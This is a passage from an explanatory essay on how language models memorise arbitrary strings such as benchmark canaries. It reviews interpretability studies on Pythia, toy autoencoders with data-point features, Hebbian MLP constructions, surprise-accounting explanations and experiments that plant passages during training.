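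One neuron, in layer 5, did have a fairly clear meaning. It was more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. However, the neuron also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", and part of its effect was to amplify an answer that earlier layers had already computed.

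After six or seven months of full-time work, the researchers essentially gave up on finding the mechanism. They recommend treating these layers as a black box and studying the vectors that come out. They also acknowledge that 1,500 facts are too few to determine what 50,000 neurons do. In a later review of the project, Nanda called its results "fairly negative" and said they had helped turn him away from ambitious reverse engineering.

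### Why pure memorisation has no relevant macrofeatures

In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind researchers consider whether anyone could have succeeded. They distinguish two kinds of feature. A microfeature is specific to one example or a small cluster of closely related ones, such as "this is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature is shared by many examples, such as "the first name is George". A macrofeature is relevant if it helps to predict the output, and being called George helps little in predicting a person's sport.

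In a pure memorisation task, all you can learn from seen examples about new ones is how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers, for example, doesn't help you work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Such a task has no relevant macrofeatures by definition, because a relevant macrofeature would help you make better guesses about new examples. The argument applies only to features available before the model has looked the answer up, so it doesn't rule out a feature like "plays basketball", which is the answer itself.

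This limits what a neuron in the middle of the network can represent. It might represent an irrelevant macrofeature. Pythia's lookup layers do pass along first names, for instance, but that doesn't explain how they find the sport. The alternative is some mixture of microfeatures. *Every* neuron fits that description exactly, as long as the list of possible inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is finite:

$$n(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} n(x_i)\,\mathrm{is\_}x_i(x).$$

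The formula just lists the neuron's output for each input. In this sense each neuron is a lookup table, and the network adds the tables together.

The same is true of networks that generalise, but their neurons often have better descriptions. If a neuron's table in an image classifier has high values for exactly the pictures with a vertical edge on the left, we can describe the neuron as "vertical edge on the left" and discard the table. The researchers argue that no such description can replace the table in pure memorisation.

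### Four names and two neurons

Suppose coin tosses assigned each of four people to a red or a blue team, and a network with two neurons has memorised the teams. The network subtracts neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's and answers "red" if the difference is positive.

| Name | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Difference | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo Marsh | 3 | 2 | 1 | red |
| Tess Bell | 1 | 0 | 1 | red |
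| Lena Pike | 2 | 3 | −1 | blue |
| Omar Finch | 0 | 1 | −1 | blue |

The network always identifies the right team, but neither neuron can do so alone. Neuron 1 is most active for Marsh, then Pike, Bell and Finch, whose teams are red, blue, red and blue, so no cut-off separates the teams. The same is true of neuron 2. The best available description of what neuron 1 represents is "three parts Marsh, two parts Pike and one part Bell", which just restates its column in the table.

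A circuit diagram of this network would have two nodes, each labelled with a column of numbers, and an output that subtracts one column from the other. The result is the list of teams, which we already had. If the coins had landed differently, training would have produced different but equally arbitrary numbers.

The argument has a gap, though. The definition of pure memorisation excludes features that help with unseen examples, but a feature can still fit the training examples by coincidence. Pike and Finch are animals, whereas Marsh and Bell are not, so the macrofeature "the surname is an animal" correctly predicts all four teams. The network could use this rule to fit its training data. This would still be pure memorisation, because the rule would be useless for a fifth person, whose team would also depend on a coin toss.

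The longer a random list is, the less closely an unrelated property is likely to match it by chance. If 1,500 people were randomly assigned to two teams, even the best of 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no properties would match only about 55% of the assignments. A network could combine hundreds of these weak matches to get every team right, but a description of them would be no clearer than the list of teams.

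### The comment on canary strings

LawrenceC, presumably the interpretability researcher Lawrence Chan, extends this argument to canary strings in a comment on the first post of *Fact Finding*. The comment appeared between 23 December 2023, the date of the post, and 5 January 2024, when its author added a note about the team's unsuccessful experiments with a toy model of integer pairs.

LawrenceC agrees with the researchers that pure memorisation is a major reason for pessimism about fully reverse-engineering a language model, and gives canary strings as an especially clear case. An athlete's surname can be a clue to where their family comes from, and therefore to their likely sport, but a canary's digits contain no such clues. Existing models can still reproduce some canaries, so even very large networks must be doing some pure memorisation, and it is unclear whether a good mechanistic account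 of it should exist. In the worst case, LawrenceC writes, the network uses hash and lookup, and there are "no nontrivial, interpretable features to recover".

In the worst case, a model would produce a canary roughly as follows. Attention heads gather the digits so far. Some layers scramble them into a vector that has no systematic relation to the vectors for other runs of digits, and later layers map that vector to the next digit. The program appends the digit, and the process repeats. All you could say about the scrambled vector is which digits it came from.

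This claim is speculative. Nobody in this exchange had looked inside a model while it recited a canary, and the experiments on Pythia had already ruled out the strict form of hashing for athletes' names. A canary may well be closer to the strict form, because its digits give the early layers fewer patterns to exploit, but that is also a guess.

### Three parts of a canary completion

When someone asks a chat model for a benchmark's canary string, the model has to do three things:

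- **Recognise the request.** It has to know what a canary string is and which benchmark the user means.
- **Produce the format.** In the common format, the digits come in groups of 8, 4, 4, 4 and 12, separated by hyphens.
- **Supply the digits.** It has to produce the values that belong to this particular identifier.

Only the digits are pure memorisation. The skills needed to recognise the request are useful in many other conversations, and a model can learn where the hyphens go from other identifiers. We should therefore expect macrofeatures for both the request and the format, such as "the user is asking about a benchmark" or "this is the end of a group of digits".

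These parts can occur separately. When asked about the BIG-bench canary, GPT-4o mini made up a string of roughly the right kind but with the wrong content. The Hubble models' weights contained the digits for their invented people, but a name alone was not enough to retrieve them.

The division is less neat when the prompt is the first half of the string. The prompt then contains no request to recognise, and the model has to produce the rest from the digits it is given. It can do this only if it has also memorised something about the first half, so part of the recognition becomes pure memorisation too.

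The fourth post calls mixed cases "memorisation with rules of thumb". In English plurals, for example, adding an "s" usually works, but a model has to memorise exceptions such as "children". The Google DeepMind researchers expect to find macrofeatures for the rule and pure lookup for the exceptions. In another example, two facts about each item tend to go together, so a network can store the pair more efficiently than two separate facts.

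A canary completion as a whole belongs in this category, but the rule determines much less of the output than it does with plurals. Apart from the hyphens, the format fixes only 6 bits. The other 122 are random and independent, so there are no correlations between digits that would shorten the description. An explanation could fully account for the recognition and the format without explaining why one digit follows another.

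The athlete task also mixes memorisation with some useful patterns, as the classifier's 50% accuracy on the summed names shows. This makes it harder to draw conclusions from the researchers' failure to explain the lookup in Pythia. They might have failed because pure memorisation is impossible to interpret, as the fourth post suggests, or because current methods cannot explain computations tangled across five layers, whatever the task.

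### Features for single strings

The definition rules out general features that predict the 122 random bits, but a network could still have a clean feature for the string as a whole. "This is the BIG-bench canary" is a microfeature, which a single neuron or direction could represent. *Fact Finding* makes a similar point about athletes. A lookup table takes a lot of information to describe, but it would still be easy to interpret if the network had one neuron per person. However, the paper argues that this would be inefficient and that there is no particular reason for training to favour a readable solution.

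At least one model seems to have something close to one neuron per person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to different prompts about the same person or place. They took the best candidate for each of 200 popular entities and reversed its activation. For 131 of them, this substantially damaged the model's recall of the entity without destabilising the model. Reversing the Barack Obama neuron cut recall of Obama to 12% of its normal level but barely changed recall of Donald Trump.

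They also tried the reverse. In 109 questions that the model could answer, they replaced the entity's name with a placeholder and activated that entity's neuron. The model's top five predictions included a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The evidence was weaker in the six other models they tested.

These results are hard to reconcile with those from Pythia, where different facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons. The two studies used different models and searched for different things. Yona and colleagues looked for neurons that identify an entity, mostly in the first six layers, whereas *Fact Finding* looked for the computation that turns a name into a sport. Both could be right if a neuron for Obama identifies him and a diffuse lookup then retrieves the facts about him. If canaries work the same way, we might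 be able to find and disable the feature for a string without understanding how the model gets from that feature to the digits.

Obama also differs greatly from a random identifier, because the model needs to recognise him in many contexts. LawrenceC calls "Michael Jordan" a macrofeature, although the fourth post uses him as its example of a *micro*feature. Jordan is one example in a dataset of 1,500 athletes, but thousands of passages in a web-sized training set mention him. A widely copied canary falls in between, because it is a single string that may occur in hundreds of documents. So whether a feature counts as general depends partly on what we count as an example.

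Even hash and lookup could allow such features if the hashed vectors for different strings are nearly at right angles, because each string would then have a direction almost to itself. You could not predict that direction from the digits, but you could find it by running the model on the string.

### Shared procedures for arbitrary content

The definition also allows for a general procedure that recalls arbitrary content. In a telephone directory, for example, nothing about a name predicts the number, but anyone can learn to look numbers up.

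Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show how an MLP could work like this. They build one by formula, without any training, to store a list of arbitrary pairs of keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$. Given a query $q$, it outputs

$$\sum_i K(k_i, q)\, v_i$$

up to a constant factor, where $K$ measures how similar the query is to each key. This is a Hebbian memory, meaning one that stores each pair by adding a separate term to its weights. If the query matches one key closely and the others only faintly, the sum is close to the right value plus some interference. For a canary, the key could be the digits so far and the value could be the next digit. The content would be arbitrary, but a single equation would describe how the model recalls it.

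Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP of a common type is equivalent to a memory of this kind. That sounds as though it settles the matter, but the proof is too general. Write the MLP as $B\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ contains the activations of its neurons, and choose any $F$ examples for which the matrix $\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ is invertible. Then

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_i B\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = B\hat\Sigma\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = B\phi(z).$$

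The left-hand side is a similarity-weighted sum of the outputs for the chosen examples, and the right-hand side is the original MLP. The theorem holds for any sufficiently varied set of examples, including ones the model has never seen. It therefore does not identify which strings a model has memorised, and like the lookup-table description of a neuron, it applies equally to networks that generalise.

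The constructed network is better evidence, but it shows only what is possible. A companion post, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), describes the approach as "constructive, rather than mechanistic" and leaves open whether the theory can explain the MLPs in pretrained language models. The constructions also need more parameters than trained MLPs to store the same number of facts, so training probably finds something more compact.

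In a small experiment in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each connecting a subject to an attribute through a relation such as "birthplace". The vector for each subject came to contain a sum of all its attributes, and the MLP learned to pick out the one that matched the relation in the question. When the researchers kept this MLP fixed and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, it worked on a new set of random facts without retraining. The MLP had therefore learned a shared procedure for selecting attributes, while the facts were stored in the subject vectors.

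However, the answers were in the subjects' vectors, so the lookup table had only moved. Each subject in this experiment was a single token with its own vector. A canary is a run of many tokens, so earlier layers would have to build the vector that contains the answer. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that something like this may happen in real models for names of several tokens, but building that vector is the step that remained unexplained in Pythia.

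### Whether a lookup table is an explanation

If a list of the digits is the best account we can give, does it count as an explanation? The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, has proposed a way to decide. Hilton (2024), in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, suggests scoring an explanation by how much surprise is left once you have it:

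$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are in bits. The surprise of the explanation is the number of arbitrary choices in it, and the surprise given the explanation reflects how unlikely the behaviour would still be if you knew only the explanation. A lower total is better.

The example in the ARC post is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so without an explanation the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs 1 bit. Since an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, the total falls to

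$$1 + 256\log_2\frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107 \text{ bits}.$$

One half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of them is always true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

We can apply the same method to a canary. Without an explanation, the surprise that a model outputs one particular set of random digits is 122 bits. Listing the digits reduces the surprise to zero, but the list itself contains 122 bits, so the total doesn't change. The digits have no hidden pattern, like the one in the logic circuit, that would allow a shorter explanation. According to ARC's post, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

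The table may not be the best explanation for the athletes. A list of 1,500 answers would contain about 2,400 bits if the three sports were equally common. An explanation that used rules of thumb about names could need somewhat fewer bits, so it would score better than the list.

The same way of thinking makes hash and lookup look less pathological. ARC expects that no explanation of a circuit implementing a cryptographic hash function will do better than treating its output as random. On this view, "these layers scramble the digits, and those layers store the answers" would be a good explanation if it were true. We would understand the algorithm even though the explanation contained no interpretable features of the content.

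Still, a table only explains what the model outputs. The five layers in Pythia contain roughly 250 million weights, and a list of 2,400 bits does not explain why those weights produce it or which of them we could remove. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest asking why a model behaves as it does instead of how, for example by estimating which training examples influenced an output. For a canary, this might show which copies of the string mattered most, which would be useful but would not reveal the mechanism. They also considered looking for structure in how the computation is spread across neurons, such as many weak, independent contributions, but saw no efficient way to search all such hypotheses.

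The table also covers only the inputs it lists. A real prompt might contain one wrong digit, start in the middle of the string, or put the string in an unfamiliar document. Nobody could have used a list of the letters to predict how well Pythia-1B would do with the partly randomised text in Speicher and colleagues' experiments, because that depends on how the model uses its context.

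## The case that each memorised item gets its own direction

A network could store strings in an easily interpretable way by using one neuron for each memorised sequence. The neuron would be active only when its sequence appeared, and its outgoing weights would produce whatever comes next. But the five layers that look up athletes' sports in Pythia have about 50,000 neurons, so storing 50,000 sequences this way would leave none for anything else.

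In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic describe the idea of giving each memorised item its own direction as naive and extremely inefficient, but point out that it suits superposition very well. The text at a given point can match at most one memorised sequence, so detectors for whole sequences would never be active together and wouldn't interfere. A layer could therefore hold far more detectors than it has neurons. The researchers tested the idea on a network small enough to draw.

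### An autoencoder with a fixed training set

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output its own input after passing it through a narrow layer. Elhage and colleagues trained theirs on an unlimited supply of new examples, so it had nothing to memorise. Henighan's team trained the same network on a fixed set of $T$ examples.

Each example is a list of $n = 10{,}000$ numbers, which stand for the features of some input. A number is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1, so an average example has ten active features. The researchers then rescale each example to length 1. The network turns an example $x$ into a hidden vector $h$ with only $m$ dimensions and tries to recover $x$ from it:

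$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The weights are tied, meaning that the same matrix $W$ compresses the input and, transposed, decompresses it. Training minimises the average squared error,

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_x \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Because every example has length 1, a network that always outputs zeros has an error of exactly 1.

In the main experiments $m = 2$, so each hidden vector is a point on a plane. The researchers trained each network for 50,000 steps, using the whole training set at every step and a little weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero). The results depended on careful tuning, and in some experiments the researchers trained several networks and kept the one with the lowest training error. They say they chose the task to produce the most extreme version of the effect.

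### Polygons of training examples

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. With unlimited data, these directions form a regular polygon. With a small training set, they show no clear pattern, but the hidden vectors of the training examples form a regular polygon, with one corner for each example. Henighan and colleagues call the direction of such a vector a "single data point feature", in contrast to a generalising feature.

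A circle works because a straight line can separate any one point on it from all the others. The calculation is simple if the examples $X_1, \dots, X_T$ have no active features in common, which makes them orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Two examples share only $10{,}000 \times 0.001^2 = 0.01$ active features on average, so this is true of about 99% of pairs. Let $u_1, \dots, u_T$ be evenly spaced directions in the plane, and choose

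$$W = r\sum_i u_i X_i^\top, \qquad b = -c\sum_i X_i.$$

For the input $X_j$, the hidden vector is $r u_j$ and the output is

$$x' = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(r^2\, u_i \cdot u_j - c)\, X_i.$$

The network has to output $X_j$ and nothing else. The hardest examples to suppress are the neighbours of $X_j$ on the circle, at an angle of $2\pi/T$. The output is exactly right if

$$r^2 = \frac{1}{1 - \cos(2\pi/T)}, \qquad c = r^2 - 1.$$

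For five examples, $r^2$ is about 1.45 and $c$ about 0.45. According to the paper, there is no limit on the number of examples if the computer has infinite numerical precision. In practice, the numbers grow quickly. For 30 examples $r^2$ is about 46, and for 1,000 it is about 50,700, so the network has to produce the right answer as a small difference between two very large numbers. The trained networks behaved somewhat like this idealised solution, with hidden vectors that grew longer as the training set grew to about 30 examples.

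To measure how much room an example gets, the researchers define its dimensionality as

$$D_{X_i} = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i \cdot h_j)^2},$$

where $\hat h_i$ is $h_i$ scaled to length 1. The sum in the denominator includes the example itself, so an example with a dimension to itself scores 1, and overlap with other examples lowers the score. Take five examples in two dimensions, 72 degrees apart and all at distance $r$ from the centre. The numerator is $r^2$. The denominator is $r^2$ times

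$$1 + 2\cos^2 72^\circ + 2\cos^2 144^\circ = 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5,$$

so each example has a dimensionality of 1/2.5 = 0.4. In general $T$ evenly spaced examples share the $m = 2$ dimensions equally and get $2/T$ each, which is what the researchers measured in networks with small training sets.

### From examples to features

These networks can represent whole examples or individual features, and the size of the training set determines which. Each feature appears in about one example in 1,000, so in a training set of 100 examples, about 95% of the features that appear at all appear only once. Nothing in the data distinguishes such a feature from the other one-off features in the same example, so treating the whole example as the unit loses nothing.

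With about 5,000 examples or more, the network represents features instead. It represents five of the 10,000 as directions that form a pentagon, and barely represents the rest. The five features' dimensionality is noticeably below 0.4 because each of the other 9,995 still overlaps with them slightly. This solution generalises only in a weak sense, since 99.5% of new examples contain none of the five features, but a network with two hidden dimensions can't do much better.

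At intermediate training set sizes, neither the examples nor the features form a clean shape, and both have low dimensionality. The error on new examples also rises above its level for smaller training sets before it falls.

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment from the description in the paper, which includes his comments. He found the same three regimes and similar shapes, but his numbers were different:

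| | Original | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered middle begins | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Generalising features begin | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest error on new examples | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Jermyn got the same results when he repeated the runs, and neither he nor the original team could identify the cause. They suspect some difference in settings and say they care only that the transition exists. That is reasonable for their purposes, but an error of 1.01 is barely worse than outputting nothing, while an error of 5,000 is far worse, so we can't use the toy model to predict how badly a half-memorising network will behave.

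Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, also replicated most of the findings. He used 1,000 features, each zero with probability 0.99, and saw the same shapes and the same rise and fall in error. The rise and fall also appeared when he used other measures of error and when he added a ReLU between the two layers, so it doesn't depend on the details of one network.

### Double descent without label noise

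This rise and fall is a form of double descent. It appears as the training set grows, so over some range more data makes the network worse. Nakkiran and colleagues had already found such a range in larger networks. *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (Boaz, 2019) reports that their image classifiers showed double descent with label noise. With label noise, some training images have the wrong label, so a classifier that fits them all has to learn mistakes.

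Henighan and colleagues attribute the noise in the autoencoder to compression. Two hidden dimensions cannot encode 10,000 features without error, however sparse the features are, and this error has much the same effect as noise in the labels. The labels themselves are never wrong, because the correct output is always the input.

The geometry suggests how the error rises above 1. When the training set is small, most of the features in a new example were never active in training, so the hidden vector stays close to zero and the network outputs almost nothing. With 1,000 training examples, about 63% of all features have appeared at least once. A new example then activates a mix of weights that training made large for other purposes, and the network outputs fragments of the examples it memorised. This would also fit Jermyn's results, since his networks made far larger errors and their biases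 peaked at about three times the size.

Two hidden dimensions are a special case, and training sometimes fails. In some runs the examples ended up on two circles of different sizes. When the network had more than three hidden dimensions, training was much more consistent. To check that the double descent wasn't an artefact, the researchers varied $m$ and $T$ together and averaged four networks for each combination. They again found regions where more data made the results worse, and others where a larger network did.

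With $m = 4$, less weight decay made the rise in error larger, and raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 1 removed the rise. Longer training also made the rise larger. Earlier work on double descent had found the same.

### How many times a network must see something

Jermyn then asked what determines when a network begins to learn generalising features. The original team suggested two possibilities. Memorisation might break down because weight decay stops the weights from growing large enough to separate so many examples. Or the network might need to train on each feature several times, alongside different features, before it can distinguish that feature from the others.

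Jermyn varied the weight decay and the switch didn't move, although more weight decay should have brought it forward if weight decay were responsible. When he varied how rare the features were, the switch always came once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set. Ten is a rough figure, since the networks in the original paper switched after about five appearances and those in Jermyn's own replication after about 20. The pattern was also less tidy with more hidden dimensions, so he thinks something else may also be involved.

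Hobbhahn's version fits this explanation. His features were ten times as common, and double descent came at a training set one-tenth the size.

Jermyn's second extension shows why language models might still have data-point features, even though they train on so much text that they might be expected to be well past the switch to generalising features. He trained a network on 30,000 examples, easily enough for generalising features, but included one example five times. The network learned only four of the usual five features and used the remaining corner of the pentagon for the repeated example. When he repeated several examples, each replaced a feature, and when he repeated more than five, the network memorised five of them and learned none of the features. Two or three copies of an example had no effect.

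A simple comparison of costs predicts roughly how many copies it takes. Let $S$ be the probability that a feature is zero, $A$ the typical size of an active feature and $N$ the number of features. A feature appears $T(1-S)$ times, so learning it removes an error of about $A\,T(1-S)$. An example contains $N(1-S)$ active features, so memorising one that appears $R$ times removes about $A\,R\,N(1-S)$. Memorisation is the better use of a direction if

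$$R\,N(1-S)\,A > T(1-S)\,A, \quad\text{or}\quad R > \frac{T}{N}.$$

This argument leaves out constant factors. With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, $T/N$ is 3, and five copies were indeed enough. In Jermyn's noisy data the boundary was close to $R = 0.4\,T/N$ for large training sets, but smaller sets needed more copies than the formula predicts. According to the formula, the rarity of features makes no difference, but his test couldn't confirm that because it compared 10,000 features with 1,000 that were ten times as common, changing both rarity and number.

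Under the formula, doubling the size of the corpus doubles the number of copies needed. The trend matches the Hubble models, where the same planted texts left weaker traces in the larger corpus. A network with room for only five directions has to give up a fifth of what it has learned in order to store one example. This crowding out is probably much milder in a language model, which has thousands of dimensions per layer.

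Near the boundary, some networks memorised a repeated example and later lost it. Others, trained on 10,000 examples without repeats, briefly learned generalising features but lost them by the end of training. So a snapshot from partway through training can be misleading about which kind of direction a network will end up with.

### A search for memorised digits

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, looked for data-point features in a slightly more realistic network. It had one hidden layer of 512 neurons and classified MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Although the features in such a network are unknown, the training examples are known, so one can measure how much of a direction each example has to itself.

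A real image will activate some generalising features even if the network has also memorised it. Olah therefore looked for the direction $v$ that sets the image apart most:

$$D_i^* = \max_{v} \frac{(v^\top h_i)^2}{v^\top H v}, \qquad H = \sum_j h_j h_j^\top.$$

The denominator is the sum of the squared overlaps between $v$ and the hidden vectors of all the images.

Most images had about the same score, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah was tempted to think the network had memorised them as special cases, but he called the evidence far from conclusive.

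Hobbhahn reproduced the curve of scores, but his results in *More findings on maximal data dimension* make the memorisation reading doubtful. The curve hardly changed between a randomly initialised network and a fully trained one, and the images stayed in much the same order, even though an untrained network has memorised nothing. Misclassified training images, which he had expected to have low scores, were also spread evenly along the curve. He still thinks the measure captures something, partly because it tracks the switch from examples to features in the toy autoencoder.

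A little algebra shows what the measure may be picking up on MNIST. If $H$ is invertible, the best direction is $v = H^{-1}h_i$, and

$$D_i^* = h_i^\top H^{-1} h_i.$$

This quantity, which statisticians call leverage, measures how unusual a data point is compared with the rest. A random network turns unusual digit images into unusual vectors, so those images would score highly whether or not training had given them their own directions.

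### A detector for a run of tokens

Olah has also sketched what a data-point feature might look like in a language model. In the simplest version, a feature activates when the last $N$ tokens exactly match a particular pattern, and it predicts one specific next token. He was thinking of long quotations, such as passages of Shakespeare or the US Constitution, which he thinks a good language model ought to be able to recite. But the text does not need to make sense, so the sketch would work equally well for a random identifier.

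One way to build such a detector extends the logical AND for two names to $N$ tokens:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathrm{match}_k - (N-1)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{match}_k$ is 1 if the right token is in place $k$ and 0 otherwise. If all the tokens match, $f$ is 1, and if even one is wrong, $f$ is 0. With one token per digit and $N = 8$, a detector for eight random digits would almost never activate by accident. To recite the remaining 24 digits of a 32-digit identifier, the model could use a new detector for each digit. Olah expects that one feature could also predict several later tokens, with attention heads passing its signal forward. The model would then need some way to keep track of its place in the string.

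If recall depends on detectors that each read only a short run of tokens, earlier text shouldn't affect it. Pythia-1B's success with partly randomised text in Speicher and colleagues' experiments fits this, but its drop in accuracy when they deleted the earlier text does not. At the least, something else in the context seems to control whether the detectors work.

A more basic problem is that the toy autoencoder never has to detect a sequence of tokens. It receives each example all at once, and its hidden vector $Wx$ is a weighted sum of the input, whereas a sequence detector has to compute an AND over its tokens. For millions of detectors to share a smaller number of neurons, the network would have to compute in superposition, which is harder than storing directions in superposition.

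Researchers disagree about whether small trained networks compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a task in which a network with 50 neurons has to compute a separate ReLU for each of 100 rarely active inputs. According to one group, a network trained on the usual squared error succeeds mostly by exploiting a quirk of the task. Another group found a network that computes in superposition, but only by training it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily. A network can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether it does may depend on how errors are scored in training. Language models are trained on a different measure, the log probability of the next token.

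### How clean the storage would be

The data-point account is compatible with LawrenceC's view of what a recalled string contains. "This is training example 17" is a microfeature, and it doesn't explain why one random digit follows another. The two accounts differ on how the string is stored. In the example with four names and two neurons, each neuron represented an arbitrary mixture of several people. If each memorised item has its own direction instead, researchers could label that direction, check when it is active and try removing it.

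The toy autoencoder stores examples cleanly because of how the researchers built the task. Henighan and colleagues found that networks treat examples as features most clearly when the examples are orthogonal and of similar length. Equal lengths are probably the easier condition for a language model to meet, because transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. Length clearly mattered in the runs that ended with two circles. A point on the smaller circle can lie behind its neighbours on the larger one, where no straight line would separate it from the rest, so the network had to leave a wide gap where the two groups met.

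Orthogonality is more doubtful. Two identifiers in similar files share their format, the words that introduce them and often the whole surrounding notice, so their activations should be similar at first. Earlier layers would have to separate those activations before the identifiers could have nearly orthogonal directions, which is what the hashing step in hash and lookup does. The two accounts may therefore describe the same mechanism.

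A theoretical result for image generators shows how clean storage can be when the conditions are right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, study a two-layer network that learns to remove noise from images. They prove that if it has at least one hidden neuron per training image, its training error has a local minimum at

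$$W = (r_1x_1 \;\; r_2x_2 \;\; \cdots \;\; r_nx_n \;\; 0 \;\; \cdots \;\; 0),$$

where each $x_i$ is a training image and each $r_i$ is just a scaling factor. The images are stored in the weights, one per neuron, and a memorised image activates almost nothing but its own neuron. When the researchers trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the faces appeared in its weights. With 10,000 photographs, the weights captured general statistics of faces instead. They also prove that a network can store duplicated images this way while it generalises over the rest, much like Jermyn's network with a repeated example.

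However, this is the lookup table with a neuron for every item, so it provides no evidence about superposition. The proof also assumes that every pair of images points at least slightly away from each other. At most $d + 1$ vectors can do that in $d$ dimensions, although the researchers say similar conclusions hold more generally.

Their experiments on larger image generators are more informative. Memorised images produced "spiky" activations, in which a few neurons were far more active than the rest, while new images produced more even activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used generator, this difference distinguished 500 memorised images from 500 others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.987. Memorisation can therefore be detected in a large network that wasn't designed to reveal it. But the spikes don't show that each image has its own direction, because several memorised images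 could share the same few neurons.

These networks and the toy autoencoder also have an easier task than a model reciting a canary. They only have to reproduce something already in the input, at least in noisy form, whereas a model given the first half of an identifier has to produce the second half, which is not in its input.

The idealised polygon solution can do this, but only when it isn't crowded. Take part of a training example $X_j$, rescale it to length 1, and let $p$ be its overlap with the full example, $X_j \cdot x$. The output is then

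$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (1-p)\,r^2\big)\,X_j.$$

If the part contains half of the example's squared length, $p$ is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. With five examples in memory, the output is 0.58 times the whole example, including the features missing from the input. With eight or more, the output is zero, even though the network still reproduces every complete example perfectly. More hidden dimensions would help, but a network that reconstructs its training data perfectly may be unable to recall it from a part.

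The evidence for clean storage is weaker when the task is to predict arbitrary outputs. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a small network trained on a completely random table of bits, a task that requires pure memorisation but no reproduction of the input. The network learned the table perfectly, but its solution was spread fairly evenly across all the neurons. It stored about 2 bits per parameter. The best solution the author could construct by hand stored only 1.58, so the author couldn't fully explain what the network was doing.

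Hobbhahn ran into a similar problem. When he trained small networks on orthogonal inputs without noise, he could read the stored dictionary directly from the weights. Slightly more complicated networks memorised their data just as completely, but he found no reliable way to extract a readable dictionary from them. One network, trained with the kind of error measure that language models use, memorised every item, yet its hidden vectors for different items all pointed in almost the same direction. He suspects that some parts of memorisation will always be messy.

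## The case that verbatim recall reuses ordinary language modelling

A model can recite a passage without having stored every word of it. In the boathouse sentence, "boot" is a reasonable guess after "one left", so a model may need to memorise little more than the trumpet. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that several tokens in the prompt together trigger information about some of the words that follow, and that the model's ordinary language ability supplies the rest. If so, there may be no separate store of memorised text to find or remove.

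### Planting passages in Pythia

Huang and colleagues collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from news, Wikipedia, research papers, code and novels, all published after the cut-off date of Pythia's training data. They checked that the passages had no substantial overlap with that data, and made a second version of each by shuffling its tokens. They then continued training two copies of a saved Pythia checkpoint on the same data in the same order, but planted passages at regular intervals in the data for one copy and used the other as a control.

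A passage's score was the longest stretch that the model could recite when given 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from it. After a single exposure, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recited about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and 5 of a shuffled one. The figures for real pretraining are probably lower, because the experiment averaged each training step over 128 examples, whereas Pythia's original training used 1,024, so each passage had more influence on the step. The experiment also used roughly double the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights.

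They did not find a single threshold for how many copies of a passage a model needs to memorise it. In a sample of passages that the same model had memorised from its original training data, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples, or roughly 20 times or more in the corpus of about 98 million examples. The researchers examined the other 6% by hand and concluded that memorisation from one or two copies was probably an illusion. Just over half of these passages followed a template whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and 21% were variants of more common text, with different spacing or punctuation, for example. Most of the rest continued an obvious pattern such as a numbered list. A checkpoint saved before the model had trained on such a passage could already produce it, or something close to it.

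### Why shuffled text is harder

Huang and colleagues tested whether better language models memorise more by planting ordinary and shuffled passages at early, middle and late checkpoints. They used a model with 160 million parameters after 40 exposures and one with 2.8 billion after 20. Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches, and the larger model reproduced more than the smaller one despite half as many exposures. With one exception, the models reproduced less of the shuffled passages than of the ordinary ones. The gap narrowed when the passages appeared five times as often.

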